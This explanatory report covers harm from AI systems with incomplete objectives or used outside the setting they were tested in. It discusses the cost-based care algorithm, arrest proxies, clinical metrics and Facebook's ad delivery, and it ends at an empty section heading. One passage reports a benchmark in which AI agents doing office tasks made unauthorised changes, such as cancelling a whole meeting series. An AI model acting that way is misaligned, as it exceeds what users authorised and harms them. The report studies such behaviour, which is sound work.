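# AI systems with flawed objectives or used outside the setting they were tested for

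## Two ways a working system does harm, and the terms needed

An AI system can work as designed and still harm people. Most measured cases involve systems that predict something about a person, such as whether a patient is ill or a borrower will repay, or systems that choose what a person sees. The harm arises in two main ways, and both can occur in the same system.

A working system can do harm because its objective is wrong or incomplete. The objective is the quantity that developers build the system to maximise or minimise, such as clicks, cost or prediction error. One US health-care algorithm used patients' spending as the measure of their need for care. A system can also do harm through off-context use, which means using a model that is sound for one setting in another. A sepsis alarm from Epic, a US supplier of hospital records software, performed much worse at one university hospital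 than the company had reported.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar distinction. A wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A system with the right objective can still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The paper's example is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does badly on noisy ones and often reports high confidence in its mistakes, so the user gets no warning.

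The remedy depends on which failure has occurred. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a hiring model that rates few women as suitable, so he also collects more records of women. His model doesn't improve, because it learns from human ratings of candidates, and more ratings from the same source have the same bias.

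Tools that predict a person's risk of committing a crime show both failures. As Suresh and Guttag describe, the data use arrests as a proxy for crimes, and heavier policing of minority communities means the same conduct leads to more arrests there. Courts have then used the scores for a different purpose, to help decide how long a sentence should be. Each failure needs its own fix, because better crime data would leave the use in sentencing untested, and keeping the scores out of sentencing would not correct the arrest data.

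Measurement theory has older names for these two requirements. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) uses "construct validity" for whether an output means what its users take it to mean, and "external validity" for whether the evidence carries over to the people and setting at hand. Health spending lacks construct validity as a measure of health need because patients have unequal access to care. Detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina has good construct validity, since the disease leaves visible signs that specialists can check. Deciding whether such a detector should guide referrals in a particular clinic still requires separate evidence.

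### Why an optimiser ignores what its objective omits

A side effect is something a system causes while pursuing its objective that the objective does not take into account. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is the usual starting point for discussing side effects in machine learning, although Amodei and colleagues credit an earlier, informal discussion of "low impact agents". They describe a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its way, the robot will probably knock it over.

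Suppose the route around the vase scores 0.99 and the faster route through it scores 1.00. The score has no term for the vase, so breaking it subtracts nothing, and the optimiser picks the faster route however valuable the vase is. This is what it means to call an optimiser "indifferent" to whatever its objective leaves out.

A designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but it won't cover the electrical sockets, the walls or anything else nobody thought to list. Penalising all change to the room would give the robot a reason to resist changes that people make. Amodei and colleagues discuss subtler versions, such as comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had stayed passive. Those require a definition of "passive", which is hard to define for a robot already holding a heavy box.

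When a system is indifferent to its side effects, they could be good or bad. Amodei and colleagues argue that they tend to be harmful on average because the existing state of things often reflects what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) adds that when resources are limited, improving what the objective includes eventually means taking resources from what it leaves out.

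Their example is a content platform that values four things equally: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is finite, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. With invented starting values of 1 unit each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, the total is 16. The platform's ranking system optimises only revenue and engagement. At first the total rises, reaching 20, the most the constraint allows, when all four amounts are 5. But the system's own score is then only 10, and it can keep rising until revenue and engagement reach about 7.07 each and the other two fall to zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

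Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. If people value every attribute, if gaining more of one means losing some of another, and if the omitted attributes can fall far enough, then optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually does unlimited damage. The theorem assumes an idealised optimiser that never stops, whereas a real system may stop while total value is still rising. They also show that people can, at least in theory, keep gaining by revising the objective repeatedly. So an incomplete objective is not always harmful, but an early improvement is poor evidence that further optimisation will help.

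Researchers have also begun to count side effects in AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers specified the goal and, separately, the changes the user had authorised. The agents met the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs also included an unauthorised change, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user had asked to cancel one.

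The 12.8% figure somewhat overstates the problem. In 45 of the tasks, the request was deliberately ambiguous and the right response was to ask a question, but the scoring treated the goal as met whatever the agent did. On the other 156 tasks, the figure was 4.1%. The test also counts breaches of permission whether or not they hurt anyone, and stronger models have since appeared. The most useful finding for a buyer is probably how much the models differ. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

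### How a predictive model reaches a decision

Most of the systems in health care, lending and hiring are simpler than an agent. For example, a clinic might want a model to find patients with a certain disease. Developers start from records of past patients. Each record contains inputs, such as age and blood results, and a target, which is the recorded outcome the model will learn to predict. Here the target is a diagnosis. Because some ill patients are never diagnosed, even a diagnosis is a proxy target, one that stands in for the outcome people care about.

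In training, a program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions differ as little as possible from the recorded targets. The developers hold back some records and use them to check the finished model. For a new patient, the model produces a score, often a probability. The clinic sets a threshold, the score above which the system triggers an action, such as referral to a specialist.

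Setting the threshold requires a judgement about harms that the data alone cannot supply. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable.

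### What the performance figures measure

Suppose the clinic's model scores 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The numbers are invented.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model does not flag (810 of 900, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease (80 of 170, or 47%). A doctor looking at a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value, because nobody yet knows whether the patient has the disease.

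Plain accuracy, the share of all people the model classifies correctly, is 89% here. A rule that flagged nobody would score 90%, even though it would miss everyone it should find. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, makes the same point about screening for rare conditions.

If the model is used in a clinic where only 20 people in 1,000 have the disease, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 16 of the 20 ill people and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Positive predictive value drops from 47% to 14%, so about six out of seven alarms are false, even though the model hasn't changed. In practice, sensitivity and specificity may shift as well.

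ADNEX provides real figures to compare with the invented table. In a study of 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the 10% threshold flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones. These figures give a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 64% and a positive predictive value of 72%. The low threshold misses few cancers but produces many false alarms. The positive predictive value is still high because nearly half of these women had cancer.

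Two further measures do not depend on a threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold.

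Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a model predicts a 20% risk for each person in a group, about 20 in 100 of them should turn out to have the condition. ADNEX underestimated risk on average in that study, which found 23% more cancers than the model predicted.

A model can keep its AUROC while its calibration gets worse. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites the record of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC showed no systematic decline, so a hospital that watched only the AUROC would have missed the growing overestimate of risk.

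All these figures compare scores with the recorded target, so a model with a badly chosen target can do well on every one of them. Prediction models can also keep strong discrimination (the ability to rank cases above non-cases) or good calibration after deployment and still worsen patients' outcomes, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed. They call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. If doctors withhold a treatment because a model predicts a poor result, and the patient then does poorly, the prediction counts as correct.

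### Unequal effects without intent

Either failure can harm some groups more than others. In US law, a neutral rule or model has a disparate impact if it burdens a protected group, such as one defined by race or sex, more than others, even without intent. The European legal term is indirect discrimination.

Intentional discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, depends on the reason for a decision, as when an employer turns down an applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact depends on the results. For example, a lender's model might reject 40% of one ethnic group and 20% of another without anyone at the lender intending it. This can happen even if the model never receives applicants' ethnicity, since postcode or work history can carry much of the same information. The gap is enough to raise the question of unlawful discrimination but does not settle it, because both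 legal systems let an organisation try to justify the rule.

### Intended use, validated domain, provider and deployer

Responsibility for a system usually falls on more than one organisation. The EU AI Act, as defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguishes the provider from the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. A hospital that builds a model for use in its own wards is both the provider and the deployer.

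Intended use means the decision, people, inputs, users and setting for which the developer says the system is fit. The Act's term is "intended purpose", which is determined by the instructions for use, the technical documentation, promotional material and sales statements, so broad claims in a brochure can widen it. The Act's term for use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour is "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

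A system's validated domain consists of the populations, inputs and settings in which someone has tested it and found it adequate. This domain can be narrower than the intended use. Suppose a provider tests a model in two teaching hospitals and then declares it fit for all adult patients. A small regional hospital that follows the instructions exactly is within the intended use but outside the validated domain.

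Hospitals often differ greatly. A 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a study of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres, and every model ranked patients better at the specialist centres. Patients and measurements vary between places and change over time, so a single external validation (a test of a finished model on data from people or places not used to build it) shows only how the model performed in one place and period. On this view, a validated domain is best written as a list of places, patient groups and dates.

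The word "validation" can mislead a buyer. The AI Act defines "validation data" as data used to evaluate and tune a model during development, and "testing data" as data used to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market. A provider that reports good results on validation data in this sense may not yet have tested the finished model on anyone new.

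## Choosing what the system should predict

A model can do well on patients it has never seen and still predict the wrong thing. The first task in building or buying a system is therefore to write down the decision it will inform, the action a score will trigger, and the outcome people want from that action. Doing this before looking at the data helps, because people otherwise tend to choose the most complete and cleanest column as the target.

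*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a health system whose staff use a "risk engine". The team lead says that it predicts risk, but according to the developer's promotional material, it predicts each patient's medical costs over the next year. The team uses the scores to find patients whose health is likely to get worse and enrol them in a programme of extra help, so it wants to know who needs care that the programme can provide. The playbook calls this the ideal target and calls cost the actual target.

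The written statement for such a programme might be "Each year we offer extra nursing support to the 3% of patients who most need it, to keep them from getting worse." The statement doesn't include cost, so anyone who proposes cost as the target has to show that cost is a good measure of need.

### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a real programme of this kind, high-risk care management, which gives patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so US health systems rely on commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year.

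Ideally the places would go to the patients who would benefit most. Predicting benefit is hard, because it means estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems usually assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they predict need instead.

At the large academic hospital in the study, the algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

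The researchers linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 to medical records and insurance claims. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a gap of 26%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

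To see how much this affected selection, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the problem's size than as a forecast for a corrected model.

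The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was still $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant.

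All of these patients had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, the demands of work and child care, Black patients' lower trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors perceive them. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Doctors' review corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each band of scores. Picking the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

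The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, since the new target included health and the measure of bias counted illnesses. The researchers did not follow patients to see whether the new scores improved their health. The result does show that a developer can remove most of a large gap by changing only the target.

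### The equal-score test

The comparison at the centre of the study works for any score that ranks people for help. Let Y be the outcome people care about, R the score, and E the average. For every score r, the test asks whether

E[Y | R = r, group A] = E[Y | R = r, group B].

People with the same score should have the same average need, whichever group they belong to. At the 97th percentile, one group averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and the other 3.8, but their average costs were nearly equal. The same model therefore fails the test when need is measured by chronic conditions and passes when it is measured by cost.

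In an invented example, Ann and Beth each have four active chronic conditions. Ann lives near a clinic and cost her insurer $12,000 last year. Beth struggles to get time off work, missed several appointments and cost $8,000. A model trained on spending predicts the same amounts for next year. The programme takes everyone above $10,000, so Ann gets a nurse but Beth doesn't. At the end of the year, both women's costs match the predictions exactly.

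Now suppose everyone in Ann's group costs $3,000 per condition and everyone in Beth's costs $2,000. Patients from both groups who score $12,000 go on to cost $12,000, so the model is accurate and calibrated on its target. But the patients from Ann's group have four conditions and those from Beth's have six. More generally, if a group's spending is k dollars per unit of need and the score equals average cost in both groups, average need at score r is r/k. The groups have equal average need at the same score only if k is the same for both.

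More data or a better algorithm would not help Beth, because a more accurate prediction of her spending would still be $8,000. Removing race from the inputs would not help either, because the hospital's algorithm already excluded it. For these reasons, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes the bias from mismeasured targets as harder to detect than other kinds.

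The equal-score test suits programmes where a place given to one patient is unavailable to another. It is less suited to emergency triage, where a quick assessment uses few resources and a missed heart attack may be fatal. For one emergency department, the *Playbook* therefore focuses mainly on how often the triage system missed critical conditions in each group. Neither these group error rates nor the four-fifths ratio, which compares selection rates, measures need at equal scores.

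### Cost, avoidable cost and active conditions

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the sample and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

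| Target used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but the differences in performance were modest compared with the differences in which patients were selected. The share of Black patients among those selected was nearly twice as high with the chronic-conditions model as with the total-cost model. A developer who compared only overall accuracy might conclude that the three models were similar and choose the one with the most convenient data.

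*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares the same three kinds of target using AEquity, a statistic based on how easily a model learns from each group's data. Among patients ranked as high-risk, the difference between Black and White patients was significant when the target was total or avoidable cost, but statistically indistinguishable from zero when it was active chronic conditions. But among lower-risk patients, all the differences were significant, so a target that works well at one threshold may not at another.

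### Auditing the target

The *Playbook* turns this experience into a procedure that other organisations can follow. Applied to the choice of target, it has five steps.

1. Name the ideal outcome, starting from the decision. For the triage project, emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss. Doctors and data scientists then translated the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes that they could find in the records.

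2. List the candidate targets and how each could mislead. A clinic may want to predict which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but its records also count patients who could not get there. A model meant to predict new disease may learn from billing codes, which depend partly on a patient's doctor and insurance.

3. Measure each candidate against the ideal by group. Train a model on each target, sort patients into bands by score, and plot the average ideal outcome in each band separately for each group, with 95% confidence intervals. Then compare the groups at the threshold where the decision will be made.

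4. Choose the target whose model comes closest to equal need at equal scores while still finding the people the programme is for. If none is good enough, collect better data or stop using the model.

5. Record the reason. The record should include the ideal and actual targets, the risk of bias, the training data and how they differ from the people the model will score, and its performance on both targets, overall and by group. Adding the rejected candidates makes it easier for a later reviewer to check the choice.

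A buyer who cannot retrain a supplier's model can still do much of the third step without seeing inside it. The chart needs only the scores, the patients' groups and a measure of the ideal outcome.

Collecting better data can cost less than expected. One of the *Playbook* team's partners wanted to find people with poorly controlled diabetes. Developers usually train a model on all patients and treat those without a blood-sugar test as if their results were normal. The partner instead trained its model only on patients who had taken the test, then used it to score everyone. It planned to send home testing kits to the highest-risk untested patients. In early results, the model disproportionately identified patients of colour and people in lower-income neighbourhoods. The model could be wrong about untested patients, but the kits would provide a direct check.

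### How developers choose targets in practice

For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in health care and education. Most started with the data they had and revised the prediction target as problems appeared. They weighed a target's validity (whether it measured what they intended) against how well they could predict it, how simple it was, what it would cost and whether it would work elsewhere.

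Interviewees often compromised on validity because it was the hardest criterion to quantify. One required an AUROC of at least 0.7 before continuing with a project, but interviewees had no comparable cut-off for validity. Another interviewee tried to predict heart complications of diabetes, found this difficult, and switched to kidney complications. The new target was closely related to kidney measurements already in the model's inputs, so a good score might mean little. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, and said the concern would matter more in a clinic.

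Guerdan and colleagues argue against making developers commit to a target before they train a model, because working with the data can reveal better options. One interviewee found that pupils' performance in an early online lesson could be used as a proxy for reading ability, and checked this against test scores from the few schools that had them. Another built an accurate model for coeliac disease, then realised that only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had been tested. The model was meant for everyone entering the clinic, so the interviewee dropped the project.

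This is a good reason to let the target change, but the ideal outcome should stay fixed. Otherwise a team can switch from predicting heart disease to predicting kidney disease because the results look better, without checking whether the new model still helps with the original decision.

### Arrests, hiring decisions and other proxies

The audit is harder when nobody can measure the ideal outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates outcomes that are impossible to observe, such as a person's true criminal behaviour, from outcomes that someone could measure but usually doesn't, such as detailed health needs. A hospital can pay for better measurements, but a court cannot obtain a complete list of the crimes each defendant has committed, so its risk tools predict arrests instead.

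There is strong evidence that arrest data exaggerate offending by Black people for drug and traffic offences, where police have more discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) found a different pattern in about 3.5 million violent incidents recorded by police in 16 US states. For robbery and assault, White offenders were generally more likely to be arrested than Black offenders, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. For murder and rape, the rates were similar after adjusting for state. A single correction for race would therefore be wrong for some crimes and places. Even these comparisons are incomplete, because the data omit crimes that police never learned about.

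Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* that most tests for racial bias in these tools nevertheless treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending. Such tests have the same weakness as checking the hospital's algorithm against cost.

When a model is trained on a proxy target, adding an input can make its scores a worse guide to the true outcome, though developers often add every available input on the assumption that more information can only help. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows why. Suppose a model predicts arrest as a proxy for offending, and two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence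 there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Adding neighbourhood to the model correctly raises that person's predicted risk of arrest, but moves the score further from their risk of offending.

They prove a general condition under which leaving out an input improves prediction of the true outcome: among people who are alike on the other inputs, the input rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. The simple version of the result requires the model's prediction to be linear in that input. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, the usual advice holds and more inputs help. Developers can't check the condition from arrest data alone. They have to assume how neighbourhood relates to actual offending, and defend that assumption.

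Hiring and admissions systems often use past human decisions as a proxy for merit. Coston (2026) gives two examples in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. Amazon's recruiting algorithm penalised applications from women's colleges, and a London medical school's admissions algorithm learned from earlier decisions to screen out women and racial minorities. Britain's welfare department wanted to detect fraud but used any claim with an inaccuracy as its target, which mixed honest mistakes with deliberate deception.

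A measure of later performance can also be badly chosen. An employer might define a good worker as one who is rarely late. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that if people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, such a definition can put them at a disadvantage even when they outperform colleagues in other ways.

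Coston offers a partial test for when the ideal outcome is unavailable. The tester chooses one or more acceptable proxies, such as grades or employment after graduation, and an unacceptable outcome that the model should not predict, such as race. The tester then recalibrates the score for each outcome and compares the average prediction errors. The model passes if its error is larger for the unacceptable outcome than for every acceptable proxy, by more than chance would explain. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race.

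Failing the test is inconclusive because the test may miss a real difference. Passing is also limited evidence, since a model that predicts health costs much better than it predicts race could pass with cost as the acceptable proxy and still give sicker Black patients the same scores as healthier White patients. Coston recommends using the test alongside other checks of validity.

### When cost is what the payer wants to know

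An insurer might reply that predicting cost is a legitimate goal. After the 2019 study appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about the algorithm, Impact Pro, asking the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, the company responded that the researchers had found the model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do."

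That was true, but it does not settle whether hospitals should use the model to allocate care. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026), which discusses insurance models, likewise says that predicted spending can help set prices and financial reserves, yet be a poor basis for deciding who should receive extra care. The regulators objected to the second use. In their letter, they criticised the use of past spending "to triage and diagnose current patients" (Fierce Healthcare, *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*).

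Saving money is also a legitimate aim of a care programme, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for that reason. Even for that aim, total cost was probably not the best target. These programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up, so a payer who wants to save money should care most about avoidable costs. In the hospital experiment, the highest-risk group chosen by the total-cost model accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, hardly more than the 18.2% for the chronic-conditions model. The figure for a model trained on avoidable costs was 21.5%.

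Sometimes spending is the ideal target. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, pays private plans based on what it predicts their members will cost. Even in this case, past spending can reflect unequal access to care. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, used records of 4.4 million people to estimate what members of minority groups would have cost if they had used care as White people in similar circumstances did. For Black members, the estimate was $518 a year more than a close copy of Medicare's existing formula predicted.

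The researchers then adjusted the payment formula to add these amounts without changing total payments. The share of the variation in spending that the formula explains fell by less than 0.1 percentage points, from 12.7%, and the average error rose by at most $21, from $8,359. The added payments were examples, and Reitsma and colleagues say that policymakers should decide the actual amounts after wide consultation. The existing formula already predicted $691 more than Black members' observed spending. It therefore overpays for them relative to the care they received, but underpays by $518 relative to the care they would have received with equal access. We can't decide which benchmark is right by measuring how accurately the formula predicts past spending.

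### If every target is biased

A more general objection is that replacing one target with another just swaps one bias for another. The *Playbook* concedes part of this. A patient has to see a doctor to receive a diagnosis, so a count of chronic conditions also misses people who lack access to care. Blood pressure readings, too, exist only for people who come in for care. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) goes further and treats some measurement bias as inevitable, but adds that it matters most when it skews the target against a vulnerable group.

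So the choice depends on how large each target's error is and which group it affects. In the hospital study, the remaining error probably made the gap look smaller. If Black patients were also more likely to go undiagnosed, they were sicker than their records showed, and the real difference at equal scores was larger than one chronic condition. The laboratory results also suggested that Black patients were sicker at equal scores. These results don't depend on a doctor recording a diagnosis, although they do depend on the patient having a test.

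That reasoning doesn't apply to arrests, where the direction of the error varies by crime and place. A developer can compare candidate targets under several plausible assumptions about the offences missing from the data. If the ranking of the targets changes with the assumption, the data cannot show which target is best, and the organisation should record which assumption it relied on or decide not to use a prediction.

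## Side effects of optimising for cost, clicks and approval

A system can sort people by sex or race even when its target is measured accurately and nobody told it to sort them. Online advertising is one of the best-documented cases. A platform such as Facebook records clicks and prices almost exactly, so it largely avoids the gaps that distort records of illness or crime. The advertiser gets the cheap clicks it wants, but who sees the ad is a side effect because it isn't part of the objective.

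### How an auction decides who sees an ad

An advertiser supplies the text and image, chooses an audience (say, all adults in the country) and sets a budget. Each time someone in that audience opens a page with a free slot, the platform runs an auction among the ads that could fill it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses to rank the ads:

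total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a response, such as a click. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta's software chooses the bids for them. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a particular person will respond. The ad with the highest total value wins the slot.

Suppose an employer bids $0.50 per click for a job ad, and the platform predicts that 2% of both men and women who see it will click. Leaving ad quality aside, the ad is worth $0.010 per view. The best competing ad for Mark is worth $0.008, so he sees the job ad. For Nina, a clothing retailer bids $1.00 per click with a predicted click rate of 1.5%, so its ad is worth $0.015 and wins. The employer treated Mark and Nina identically, but Nina didn't see the job ad because the retailer was willing to pay more to reach her.

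Now take a whole day of auctions, again with invented numbers. The table gives the views on sale at each price.

| Price per 1,000 views | Views by men | Views by women |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 10,000 | 0 |
| $6 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| $8 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| $10 | 0 | 10,000 |

With a budget of $160, software that buys the cheapest views first gets 20,000 views by men and 10,000 by women. With $420 it can buy every available view, and the split is equal. The $160 could instead have bought about 14,300 views from each sex, or 28,600 in total, so the software makes the audience two-thirds male to gain about 5% more views.

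### Who saw an ad for science careers

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) found a similar pattern in a real campaign. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) to run the same Facebook ad in 191 countries. The ad targeted men and women aged 18 and over. The website first offered at most $0.20 per click, then raised its offer in 29 countries where too few people had seen the ad.

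Men accounted for about 2.53 million views and women for 1.98 million, so men had 28% more. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, at 45%.

Lambrecht and Tucker checked several explanations. Women did not ignore the ad, since they clicked on an average of 0.167% of views, compared with 0.131% for men. Women were not scarce on Facebook either, and were at least as active there as men. According to Facebook's planning tool, advertisers could reach 33 million women and 26 million men in the US with an interest in science or engineering.

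They also considered whether the algorithm had learned local prejudices about women's work. The gap was not significantly different in countries that ranked above the median for women's employment, schooling or legal equality. This check is weaker than the others because each measure was missing for more than half of the countries, and the analysis counted those countries as below the median.

The remaining explanation was price. Facebook's suggested bids, which averaged $0.45, were about five cents higher for women than for men, and the difference was concentrated among women aged 25 to 44. In an online retailer's records, women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to buy something, which may explain the higher bids. The STEM website paid the same average price per click for both sexes, about $0.12, but that is consistent with losing the more expensive auctions. Lambrecht and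 Tucker couldn't observe the auctions, and they call their evidence on price suggestive.

Similar campaigns on Google's ad network, Twitter and Instagram also got more views from men than from women (38,000 to 26,817 on Google's network). On Instagram, men were also more likely to click, so price was probably not the only cause there.

### Predictions made from a picture

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, separated the effect of price from that of predicted response. To test price, they ran one Facebook ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male at very low budgets and less than 45% male at high ones, a shift in the same direction as in the invented market.

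The researchers then fixed the budget and varied the ad. The audience for a bodybuilding ad was over 75% male and the audience for a cosmetics ad was over 90% female, although both ads had the same target audience. Most of the difference came from the image. When they swapped the two images partway through a campaign, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour. Men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly, so the platform was not simply responding to clicks.

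To test whether software was analysing the images, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but the image data were still in the file. Among all US users, the audience for invisible pictures with stereotypically male subjects was roughly 60% male, compared with 45% for those with stereotypically female subjects. Facebook was evidently classifying the pictures automatically and using the result to choose viewers.

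In the STEM study, women clicked on the ad at a higher rate than men, so they were interested in it, but the platform may have predicted from the ad's content that they would not be. The gap may therefore have come partly from a wrong prediction and not only from price.

Ali and colleagues ran Facebook ads for 11 kinds of work, all targeted at the same audience at the same time and with the same budget. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. Facebook doesn't report race, so the researchers built the target audience from North Carolina voter records, drawing Black and white voters from different regions, and inferred race from where each view took place. All the ads faced the same competition, so price alone can't explain why their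 audiences differed. The researchers note that the figures describe their own ads, not job ads in general.

A platform might answer that more men are qualified for lumber work, and US law allows advertisers to select for qualifications. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed a test of that defence in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. The tester runs two ads at once for similar jobs that need the same qualifications, at two companies, one of which employs a larger share of women. If the ad for that company reaches more women, the difference must come from something other than qualifications, such as optimisation for engagement or biased training data. Anyone who can buy ads can run the test without access to the platform's code.

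### The Dutch and French rulings

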